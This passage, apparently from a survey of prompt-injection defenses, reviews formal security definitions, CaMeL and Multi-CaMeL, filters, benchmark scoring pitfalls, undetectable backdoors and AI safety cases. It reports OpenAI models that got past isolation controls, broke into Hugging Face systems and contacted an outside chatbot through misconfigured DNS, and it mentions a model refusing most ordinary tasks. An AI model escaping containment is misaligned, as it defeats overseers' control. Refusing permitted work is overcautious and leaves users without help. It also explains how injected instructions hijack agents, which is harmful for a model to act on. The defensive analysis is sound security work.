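The zeros in the first column are not evidence that any defense works, because the undefended models also scored zero. The two removal defenses scored zero in their own games because the software deleted the secret or the tool name before the model read the text, so the model could produce it only by inventing it. Markers left the string in place and relied on the model to ignore it. Alpay and Alpay record this difference separately from the success rate, since a low rate with the string still visible depends on how the model happens to behave.

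### Why the estimate is not a bound

The definition covers every efficient attacker, but the benchmark tries only one fixed kind of alteration per game. It doesn't test attackers who rephrase their text or learn from earlier replies, and it misses violations that don't contain the exact string, such as a paraphrase of the secret. Alpay and Alpay treat a violation as proof of insecurity, but the absence of one as evidence of security only against the attacks tested.

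The samples are also very small. Under an inequality in the paper, an estimate from 16 independent pairs could be off by as much as 0.68 at 95% confidence. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 would take about 74,000 pairs, and the more precise estimate would still apply only to the same attacks.

The same problem affects a formula in the paper for layered defenses. Suppose a filter misses a share *q* of attacks, the model invents a forbidden action with probability δ when the filter works, and a final check misses a share *r* of forbidden actions. The probability that the agent carries one out is then at most

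*r* × (*q* + (1 − *q*)δ)

With *q* = 5%, *r* = 10% and δ close to zero, the formula gives about 0.5%. This is correct for a fixed mixture of attacks, but an adaptive attacker chooses a different mixture. An attacker who finds a text that the filter always misses raises *q* to 100%, and one who also finds an action that the final check always misses raises *r* to 100% as well.

### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys injections

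In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026), Dongol asks whether an injection lets an attacker learn anything they could not have learned from the agent's ordinary work. This avoids having to define acceptable behavior. A rule against revealing private data, for example, would stop a calendar assistant from answering meeting requests, because it has to tell strangers when its user is free.

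The comparison uses a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted content. The monitor is a program that allows or blocks each tool call. Take two runs in which the attacker sends the same content but the user's secrets are σ₁ in one and σ₂ in the other. The agent leaks the pair (σ₁, σ₂) if the attacker sees a difference between the runs. It is relatively secure if

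every pair (σ₁, σ₂) that the agent leaks is also a pair that the reference agent leaks

where the reference agent starts with the same memory and trusted inputs but may receive different content from the attacker. An injection that makes the assistant send the calendar is acceptable under this definition, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed it too. One that makes it send a password reset code is a leak, since no email would get the code from the reference agent.

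Dongol assumes the worst case, in which the attacker decides which texts the language model treats as instructions and when it obeys them, according to a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol's analysis therefore does not depend on how well the developer trained the model.

The main theorem is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if a monitor permanently removes every tool an injection could call at the moment the agent first reads untrusted content. The theorem assumes that each injection makes a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

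### Verdicts on existing defenses

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small agents that imitate common defenses. Ten were secure, nine leaked, and the verdict for the other six depended on what the attacker could see or on how the model behaved. These are some of the verdicts:

| Defense | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Withdraw the sending tool before reading untrusted content | Secure |
| Withdraw it after reading untrusted content | Leaks |
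| Spotlighting | Leaks, unless the model always respects the markers |
| Allow one message, which the plan sends before reading | Secure against injected messages |
| Allow one message, still unsent when the agent reads | Leaks |
| User approves the next use of a tool | Leaks |
| User approves the exact message | Secure, but leaks through timing |
| Labels on private data, as in the agent design CaMeL | One agent secure, but it blocks the honest reply too; another leaks |

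These verdicts apply to simplified models of the defenses, not the products, and many of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example. An agent that may fetch web pages only from an approved list is secure against the two injections Dongol modeled, but a third makes it leak. Like a benchmark with two attacks, a proof about two injections doesn't cover other attacks, so the theorem about withdrawing tools and the verdicts that cover whole classes of attack are much more useful.

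The verdict on spotlighting means that some possible model would obey text marked as untrusted, which is little evidence of how any particular model would behave. Evidence about real models comes from the retest by Nasr and colleagues, whose attacks got past spotlighting.

Dongol produced about 31,600 lines of definitions and proofs with Claude's help. Isabelle, a program that verifies every logical step, checked them and would have rejected a mistake like the misapplied theorem in the OCB2 proof. But it can't check whether a deployed agent meets the proofs' assumptions. One of these is that a new session clears everything the model remembers from untrusted content. In a reported attack on ChatGPT, an injected instruction survived in long-term memory and affected later conversations. Dongol shows that the guarantee fails for such an agent but holds again if the monitor also treats the stored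 memory as untrusted.

Relative security covers only information leaks, so it doesn't cover an injected payment that reveals nothing. It also excludes agents that choose each step as they go, as many coding and browsing agents do, because they have no fixed plan for the reference agent to follow. A monitor that blocks every call is secure by this definition, so developers have to test usefulness separately.

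The definition also does not account for how much an attacker learns at once. Suppose an agent's normal job is to say whether a guess at a four-digit PIN is right. For any two PINs, the agent's answer to some guess would distinguish them, so the agent still counts as relatively secure even if an injection makes it reveal the entire PIN. Dongol gives a stricter version that rules this out by requiring that the reference agent's inputs not depend on the secret.

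### What counts as winning

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks on language models have no clear test of success like the one in the encryption game. The models write free text, and whether that text is helpful and harmless, as developers want, is a matter of judgment. Even "any input that produces harmful text" is a poor definition of an attack, because it includes asking the model to repeat a harmful sentence that the attacker already has.

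Rando and colleagues point out that if a second model is the judge, a defense could run the same model internally and reject everything it flags. The defense would then get a perfect score by definition, even if the judge had misclassified some outputs.

Prompt injection adds the problem that instructions and data are both ordinary language. The sentence "Please move the meeting to Friday" in an email is information if the user asked for a summary, and a request to act on if the user asked the agent to handle scheduling. If the user said only "deal with my inbox", two careful people might disagree about which it is.

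Narrow goals are easier to define. For example, a program can check whether an agent sent money to an account outside an approved list, regardless of what the emails contained. Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want to understand these attacks study such well-defined subproblems. However, a guarantee about payments does not rule out a misleading summary.

### Which attackers to count

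Villa and colleagues follow cryptographers in considering only efficient attackers. This limit excludes very little for a single model already in use. If any short text hijacks the model, a program that prints that text is an efficient attacker, even if nobody knows the text.

Encryption avoids this problem because each user draws a fresh secret key, and a program written in advance cannot contain a key that did not yet exist. The game by Villa and colleagues trains a new model each time it is played, which has a similar effect in theory. In practice, millions of people use the same trained model, and an attacker can practice on it. It would be more realistic to require that finding a working text take some minimum effort, but there is no accepted way to prove such a minimum.

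Users of encryption can choose a longer key, which enormously increases the computation needed for the best known attacks and slows honest users only slightly. Developers of language models have no known equivalent. More training may make injections harder to find, but nobody has shown that the attacker's effort must grow faster than the developer's.

### No hard problem to reduce to

None of the three papers shows that finding a working injection would require solving a long-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Villa and colleagues' theorem about modules is a reduction, but only to the assumption that each module is secure. If both modules are language models, this assumption is as new and uncertain as the claim it supports.

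A reduction to an older problem would be difficult to find because training adjusts a model until it behaves well on examples, and nothing in that process ties the model's mistakes to a problem that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Dongol's theorem about withdrawing tools doesn't depend on a hard problem, because an injected call to a tool the agent no longer has will fail however clever the attacker is. That protection comes from ordinary software outside the model, so a proof of this kind cannot show that the model itself will resist an injected instruction.

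### What testing cannot rule out

However, hard problems can also help someone hide a weakness in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. They prove that a dishonest company could deliver a model that works normally but keep a secret key that lets the company slightly alter any application to get the decision it wants.

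The bank could not find this backdoor by testing the model's answers. Finding even one input on which the altered model and the unaltered one differ would require forging a digital signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The result applies to any classifier and any efficient test that only submits inputs and observes outputs. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove, under other standard hardness assumptions, that even someone with the full model and its training data could not efficiently detect the backdoor.

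Therefore, no number of passed tests can prove that a model from an untrusted source is free of hidden weaknesses. Similarly, the output of Dual_EC_DRBG did not reveal whether anyone held the secret number. Goldwasser and colleagues add that a classifier in which every input has an adversarial example can be indistinguishable from a perfectly robust one.

This is consistent with the certificates from randomized smoothing, because smoothing changes how the classifier answers rather than only testing it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest using noise in a similar way to disable backdoors, but this works only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes will be.

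The theorem shows only that passing every efficient test does not prove a model has no weaknesses. It does not show that ordinarily trained models contain such backdoors. Someone has to build one deliberately, which requires control over the training or the finished model, and an attacker who writes a malicious email usually controls neither. Testing can still find accidental weaknesses, as retests of image classifiers and prompt injection defenses repeatedly did.

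A dishonest data supplier has less power than a dishonest trainer. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies attackers who can plant a hidden rule only through the labels on training examples. If training can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with as many labeled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from such a defender.

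Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples that trigger the backdoor, but such examples may be very hard to find in practice. The proof also covers only deliberately planted rules. No theorem shows either that testers must eventually find the unplanned weaknesses behind most prompt injections or that they cannot.

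## CaMeL and what its guarantee covers

Nobody can prove that a language model will resist an injected instruction, so some developers have ordinary software outside the model decide which actions an agent may take. This keeps the agent within limits even when the model obeys an injected instruction. The best-known design of this kind is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2025.

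CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, to split an agent into two models. One takes the user's request and can use tools, while the other reads untrusted text and has no tools. An injection then cannot call a tool directly. It can still make the second model return a wrong answer, such as the attacker's email address in place of a colleague's, and CaMeL adds a way to catch this.

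### One request, step by step

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

1. The planning model sees the request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends a reminder to that address.
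2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The program passes the email to the reading model, which has to return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email, so the address is untrusted too.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which in this example allows only trusted recipients. If the user's policies already list Bob's address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the interpreter asks the user to approve it.

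Suppose the email also contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The planning model never reads it. The reading model might try to follow it but has no tool for forwarding, and nothing in the email can add a line to the program. If the instruction were instead to return a different address, the reading model might well return it, but the policy check would then stop the message unless the user approved it.

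### The guarantee and its assumptions

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a paper that shares an author with CaMeL, define the guarantee in two parts:

- **Control-flow integrity.** The agent's tool calls follow a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information, such as the tool descriptions. Untrusted data can affect which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a branch.
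- **Policy enforcement.** Every tool call complies with the security policy, which can take account of the values in the call and their labels.

Both parts hold for any text an attacker might write, even if that text completely controls the reading model. But they depend on four assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, because the planning model would treat text pasted in from a malicious web page as the user's instructions. The labels must be correct, so a tool must not mark a stranger's file as trusted. The policies must forbid everything the user would want forbidden. The interpreter must track the labels and apply the policies correctly.

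If a developer switches the policies off, only control-flow integrity remains, and an attacker can still influence the values in planned calls. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They found that an attacker who deceives the model reading the screen can steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own program, such as one that opens a malicious website. Policies are hard to write for such agents because the same mouse click can log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen.

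Control-flow integrity also gives little protection if the program permits too much. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. In one task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool. With policies turned off, an injection in the file succeeded once on each of the two models they tried. The agent followed its program throughout, but that program already allowed the file to trigger almost any action.

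### What CaMeL's authors leave open

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues say in their paper that CaMeL does not solve prompt injection. Someone has to write its security policies and keep them up to date. The interpreter also asks the user to approve actions the policies don't settle, and people who see too many requests start to approve them without reading. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says that any system that makes users think about security policies makes him "deeply nervous".

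CaMeL controls actions, so a poisoned document can still produce a false summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such harms, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Secrets can also leak through side channels, which are signals other than the content of a message, such as whether a program stopped with an error. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two side channels in the system and discusses a third, based on timing, that the implementation reduces.

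CaMeL's original tests on AgentDojo recorded two successful attacks, which Garby and colleagues explain. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. A label can show that the payment details came from a file, but not whether the bill is genuine. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark's code wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

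### The cost in completed tasks

The first version of the CaMeL paper, from March 2025, reported that the system completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks, the figure Tallam and Miller (2025) cite in *Operationalizing CaMeL*. The June 2025 revision reported 77%, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues, who cite the later figures, add that CaMeL made the models read and write nearly three times as much text, which makes the system slower and more expensive.

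A loss of seven percentage points would be acceptable for many uses, but losses were larger in later tests. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks, three times each, GPT-5.2 completed 67% with policies off and 37.5% with policies on. The margin of error is about 27 points for so few tasks, but a second model's completion rate fell by a similar amount, from 71% to 37.5%.

AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well. CaMeL's planning model writes the whole program in advance, so it has trouble when the next step depends on what a document contains. According to *AgentDyn*, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in *AgentDyn*'s own benchmark require this, and CaMeL completed far fewer of them than an undefended agent did. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, Foerster and colleagues kept at most 57% of leading models'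 performance.

### How the argument compares with a reduction

Like a reduction, the argument for CaMeL covers attacks nobody has invented yet. An attacker who causes a forbidden tool call must have exploited a mistake in the interpreter, a wrong label, a gap in the policies or an untrustworthy request.

CaMeL's security argument does not depend on a hard problem, as a cryptographic reduction does, so a faster algorithm would not weaken it. Users also do not have to trust the model that reads untrusted data to resist injection. They still have to trust assumptions about one particular system, which have had much less scrutiny than the difficulty of factoring. Flaws in these assumptions are easier to repair, however, because a programmer can fix an interpreter but cannot make a problem hard again once someone has found a fast way to solve it.

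CaMeL came with no proof that its interpreter enforces the policies, and the CaMeL paper described formalization as a "crucial direction" for further work. Garby and colleagues found two ways that CaMeL can leak secrets. The interpreter can fail to label a value as secret when the value depends on a secret through a condition in the program rather than a direct calculation. CaMeL also retries failed programs using a loop that the interpreter doesn't track. An attacker who can see whether a policy blocked an attempt can learn one bit of a secret, and can learn the rest through repeated attempts.

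Garby and colleagues then designed a small programming language for agents and proved a theorem about it, which the proof checker Lean verified. Roughly, changing the secret data cannot change the probability of anything an outsider observes, except whether the program finishes. It also limits how untrusted data can affect trusted actions. The theorem applies to the interpreter that actually runs the agent, so it rules out the mistakes they found in CaMeL's interpreter. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool.

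The language also lets a program declare particular untrusted data acceptable, because some tasks are impossible otherwise. The agent that Garby and colleagues built with the language completed 75% of the banking tasks on GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies on. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. In both, the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified, and the program had declared the file's contents acceptable. These attacks don't contradict the theorem, which doesn't cover data that the program declares acceptable.

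### Multi-CaMeL and its 0%

In some systems, one agent divides a job among other agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that running CaMeL on each agent does not secure the whole system. The first agent may copy text from an email into its request to a second agent, whose planning model then treats the text as an instruction from its user. Each agent works as designed, but CaMeL's guarantee depends on a trustworthy request, and that assumption fails when the request comes from another agent. The proof for OCB2 had a similar flaw, because it applied a theorem where the theorem's assumptions did not hold.

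Multi-CaMeL, their extension, separates each request between agents into an instruction, which the receiving planning model reads, and data, which it does not. The interpreter is supposed to reject any instruction that depends on the output of a tool. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on a version of AgentDojo in which several agents share the work, with 949 attack cases per model:

| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL on each agent | ASR with Multi-CaMeL |
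|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The attacks on GPT-5.5 failed even without either design, so its zero is not evidence for them. Claude Fable 5's low rates are also hard to interpret, because it refused more than half of the ordinary tasks even when there was no attack. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. About nine attacks on these two models got past CaMeL when it ran on each agent separately, all by passing from one agent's data into another's instructions.

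Multi-CaMeL blocks that route by design. Rewording the injection would not help an attacker, because the receiving planning model never sees it. The zero attack success rate on this route should therefore hold for attacks outside the benchmark, if the interpreter is correct. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter extends CaMeL's and inherits its incomplete tracking, so it may not always enforce the rule.

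The rest of the 0% attack success rate was only observed in testing. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran every test with policies off, which left attackers free to influence the values in planned calls. Garby and colleagues estimate that for 47 of the 144 combinations of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo's banking workplace, the planned calls could be enough for the attack to succeed. When they ran CaMeL on these combinations with policies off, three of 141 attacks succeeded on one model and none on the other. For cases like these, the 0% shows only that the benchmark's fixed attacks failed against Multi-CaMeL. Adding policies could extend the guarantee to more of these cases, but would probably reduce the number of tasks the agents complete.

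### An adaptive test of a defense outside the model

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues pointed out that most of the evidence for defenses outside the model came from static benchmarks, as it had for the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke. They proposed testing these defenses against an attacker who knows the policies and adapts to them. In their protocol, the attacker also tries to falsify labels, persuade users to approve harmful actions, and find side channels. Testers report the attack success rate, the share of ordinary tasks completed, the extra computation, and how often the system asks the user for approval. The last figure matters because a system could get a low attack success rate by asking for approval of every action.

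They first ran the protocol on Progent, not on CaMeL. Progent is a program that checks each tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list and can update it after seeing what the tools return. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the whole test three times and averaged the results:

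| Workplace | ASR, no defense | ASR, Progent, standard attack | ASR, Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the standard attack, though the share of user tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The result against the adaptive attack is much weaker evidence. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack template, aimed at the model that writes the permissions. They suggest that the template's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. They did not try automatically optimized attacks or attacks that use only permitted actions.

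The zeros for Workspace appeared even without Progent, so they cannot be due to it. Progent's design does not imply a zero in the other environments either. Its check always applies the list correctly, but a model that reads untrusted data can change the list.

### An output filter with no leaks in 15,000 attacks

In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler check outside the model. They work at Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the University of Michigan. In their April 2026 test, an automated attacker in the role of a chatbot's user tried to extract three secrets from the developer's hidden instructions. It made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds and learned from the replies.

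Every defense that relied on instructing the model to protect the secrets eventually failed, the first in round 49 and the last in round 277. The one that lasted longest had leaked only a fragment of the instructions in an initial test of 25 rounds, so a short test would have made it look safe. A filter on incoming messages failed sooner, in round 39. Part of that filter was ordinary code, but it had to recognize every way of asking for a secret.

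Only the configurations that filtered the chatbot's replies withstood the attacks. The filter blocks any reply that contains passages from the hidden instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000.

This zero follows from the design, largely because of how they defined a leak. Their scoring program searched replies for the exact secrets, the chatbot's name, and phrases copied from the instructions. The filter had already blocked replies with the same kind of match, so there was almost nothing left for the scoring program to find, and the result would probably still have been zero with 15 million attacks. Rando and colleagues had warned about defenses that use the same test as the evaluation.

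Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs miss secrets that the model rewords or encodes. The filter therefore guarantees only that users will not receive an exact copy of a password, and the test cannot show that no attacker learned one. Deep and colleagues also recommend keeping passwords out of the model's instructions and letting a separate service use them on the model's behalf. The model then cannot reveal them, though an attacker might still trick it into misusing the service.

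## What evidence should back a security claim

The output filter and Multi-CaMeL both had a 0% attack success rate, but a customer cannot tell from that number which attacks each design rules out and which ones just failed in the test. Most published guidance on security testing starts by advising readers to write down the claim before collecting evidence for it.

### Writing a claim that someone could refute

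In 2019, when most new defenses for image classifiers failed soon after publication, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues asked researchers building them to write down a threat model (*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Without one, they argued, a security claim is often either impossible or trivial to refute, because the developer can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic and a critic can count any failure as a break.

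Critics must also judge claims about a defense against its stated threat model. If developers claim that a defense withstands one kind of change to a picture, an attack that makes a different kind may show that the defense has limited use, but it does not refute their claim. A developer could abuse this rule by assuming a very weak attacker, so Carlini and colleagues ask that a security defense's threat model resemble some real attacker.

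"On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness" adopts Kerckhoffs's principle and sets two conditions for anything a defense does keep secret. The secret must be easy to replace if it leaks, and an attacker who queries the system must not be able to extract it. According to the paper, there is no reason to test against an attacker who is unaware of the defense. Carlini and Wagner included such an attacker in their 2017 retest, but only to show that some detectors failed even against that attacker. They later regretted not saying so and asked other researchers to stop citing the 2017 paper in support of such tests.

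The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) gives similar advice about safeguards that stop users from getting harmful help from a model. A company whose rules forbid cyberattacks, for example, should restate the rule as a requirement that its safeguards prevent them, and say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about those attackers. It should then describe its safeguards, document the evidence that they work, plan regular retests, and decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

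The AI Security Institute's summary doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. It lists static tests on existing datasets as one kind of evidence, alongside automated attacks and red-teaming, in which people try to break the system. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and still base a strong claim mainly on a static test. The institute also wants third parties to gather or assess the evidence, which makes this less likely.

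### Checking the attack and the scoring

A failed attack is evidence for a defense only if the attack was competent. Carlini and colleagues suggest running the attack on a similar system without the defense, where it should succeed. They also suggest doubling the number of steps in an automated search. If the success rate rises, the original search stopped too early. When Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, doubling the rounds barely raised the rate, so more rounds of the same search would probably have added little. A different search might still have done much better.

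A developer who tries several attacks should count a scenario as broken if any of them succeeds. Suppose two attacks each break 10 of 40 scenarios, with no overlap. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 25%, but an attacker who can use both can break 50% of the scenarios.

The ASRs being compared also have to be scored in comparable ways. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study of jailbreaks in which a new method had an ASR of 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 chances to get a harmful response to each request, and the older one had only one. If every response had a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 would be harmful 98% of the time. The two figures therefore do not show which method is better.

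Chouldechova and colleagues sent unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, 50 times each. At least one of the 50 responses counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in another study had scored 88% on the same model, under a slightly different scoring system. Repeated attempts may therefore account for most of that jailbreak's apparent strength, so a test report needs to state the number of attempts.

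The program or model that judges success makes mistakes too. If *p* is the true success rate, *h* is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and *f* is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then on average

measured ASR = *h* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true attack success rate of 50%, scored by a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. They recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack method.

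A judge's small errors matter more when attacks rarely succeed. If the true success rate is 0.1%, a judge that recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly flags 1% of failures would report about 1.1%, and more than nine in ten of the recorded successes would be false. A developer who reports a rate this low should have people check the recorded successes and a sample of the failures.

The attacker's goals also need checking. In the study that tested 17 jailbreaks, one category consisted of ten requests that were supposed to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one of the ten requests, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. The study had presented a success rate above 80% in this category as a failure of OpenAI's safeguards.

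### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a system's risk. Developers in aviation and nuclear power already write them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because AI models are harder to analyze rigorously than aircraft or power plants.

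OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's current practice in November. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. The reviews cover both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. An internal advisory group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

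Two incidents at OpenAI show why a safety case has to list its assumptions. In July 2026, models in a cybersecurity test got past controls meant to keep them offline. They reached the internet through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 20, an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through misconfigured DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses.

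Both times, the models got out through a supporting service. Anyone arguing that the training environment was isolated would have had to assume that neither service offered a way out. Writing those assumptions down would have let someone else check them. OpenAI now also has teams of its strongest models search for gaps in the isolation.

Monitoring detected the September incident within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since said that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. This is a good example of a refutable claim, because an outside assessor could give the order and time the result.

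### Matching the evidence to the claim

The guidance and the failed defenses suggest different evidence for different claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks known attacks | A static test with and without the defense, the false-positive rate, and confidence intervals | A listed attack that works on the stated version |
| Resists a stated attacker | A written threat model and adaptive tests by outsiders who know the design, with budgets and with results by scenario and number of attempts | An attacker within the stated limits who succeeds more often than the claim allows |
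| Cannot be made to do X | An argument from the system's design, a list of assumptions, and checked proofs | Any case in which the system does X |

A static test is enough to support the modest claim that a defense blocks known attacks. Running the same attacks without the defense shows whether the defense contributed to the result. The test also needs to measure the false-positive rate, the share of harmless material that the defense blocks, because a filter that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect.

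A claim that a defense resists a stated attacker covers attacks that nobody has tried yet, so no test can prove it. Adaptive tests support the claim only to the extent that the testers had the skill, time and money to succeed. The developer should therefore report how many attempts the testers made, how long they worked and what they spent on computing. The testers should come from outside the company and know the design, so that they don't waste attempts, time and money working out what the defense is.

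Testing should not be the main evidence for a claim that a system cannot do something. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker might search for one deliberately. The developer needs a reason why the failure cannot happen, such as that the payment service rejects every account outside an approved list. A person or a proof checker should examine the reasoning, and testers should then attack its assumptions. If the agent can edit the approved list, the proof may be correct, but the claim about the product is false.

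Every claim should also include the test date and the exact version of each component. A changed default setting invalidated some of Anthropic's published results for Claude 5 models. The developer should retest after any change to the model, the safeguards, the tools or the settings, and after anyone publishes an attack that defeats a similar defense. It should also set a deadline for the next test, because attackers improve even if the product stays the same.

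Meeting all these requirements would not guarantee a good test. Carlini and colleagues warn that their checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient. They expected some useless defenses to satisfy every item, and knew that some of the strongest defenses of the time did not.

### Rewriting "0% attack success on benchmark B"

Suppose a developer sells an email assistant with a filter that removes suspicious documents, and advertises "0% attack success on benchmark B". The benchmark has 40 scenarios with ten fixed attacks each. The developer's records show that 30 of the 400 attacks succeeded without the filter and none with it. The developer also ran the filter on 600 harmless documents, and it blocked 12. These results support the following claim:

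> On November 3, 2026, version 1.4 of the filter, running with version 2.1 of the assistant, stopped all 400 attacks in benchmark B, which dates from March 2026 and covers 40 scenarios. Without the filter, 30 of the attacks succeeded, in nine of the scenarios. If the 40 scenarios are a random sample of the assistant's tasks, the attacks would work in at most 7.5% of those tasks with the filter on, at 95% confidence. The filter also blocked 12 of 600 harmless documents, or 2% (95% interval: about 1% to 3.5%). Nobody has tested attacks designed to get past this filter. The developer will withdraw this claim if any of the 400 attacks works on these versions. It will repeat the test when the filter, the model or the assistant's tools change, and by May 3, 2027 at the latest.

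The 7.5% bound comes from applying the rule of three to the 40 scenarios rather than the 400 attempts, because the attempts are not independent. If the scoring program detected only 90% of the scenarios in which an attack succeeded, the bound would rise to 7.5% / 0.9, or about 8.3%.

The developer needs another test to support any claim about an attacker who adapts to the filter. It might hire outside testers, describe the filter to them, and let them practice on their own copy of the assistant. The threat model could allow an attacker to send emails to the user, but not to see the assistant's internal records. Suppose the testers make up to 200 attempts in each of 40 new scenarios, and succeed in one scenario on the first attempt and in six by the last. They have then succeeded in 15% of scenarios, with a 95% interval of about 7% to 29%. The developer should publish these figures with the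 testers' budget, because "resists prompt injection" would overstate the result.

A change to the system could support a stronger but narrower claim. If the company's mail server rejects every message from the assistant to an outside address, the assistant cannot email files to a stranger, even when an injection gets past the filter. This assumes the assistant cannot change the server's rules or send mail from another account. The guarantee also does not cover other ways of sending data, such as web requests and calendar invitations, unless the developer blocks those too.

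### What small developers can afford

A small company may not be able to afford skilled testers, but it can afford the evidence for a modest claim. By Debenedetti and colleagues' estimate, running AgentDojo on GPT-4o with and without a defense would have cost about 70 dollars in 2024. A design restriction can cost even less. An assistant that only summarizes email doesn't need a tool for sending it, and the company can remove that tool without hiring a red team.

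Developers can also make outside testing easier. In the 2018 retest of image classifier defenses, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as they did evaluating the security of the rebuilt versions. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask developers to release their code and trained models, with a simple command that runs the whole defense.

A small developer that cannot afford adaptive tests should say that nobody has run any. It may lose customers to a competitor that advertises a 0% attack success rate on equally weak evidence. Large buyers could reduce that disadvantage by asking every supplier for the same information.

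### Whether openness helps attackers

A company can share a design with testers without making it public. Publishing the design would save attackers some work, and the company has good reason not to release successful attacks before it has fixed the problem. The AI Security Institute accepts that developers will withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties, and suggests that they share the full justification with relevant outsiders and consider publishing a redacted version.

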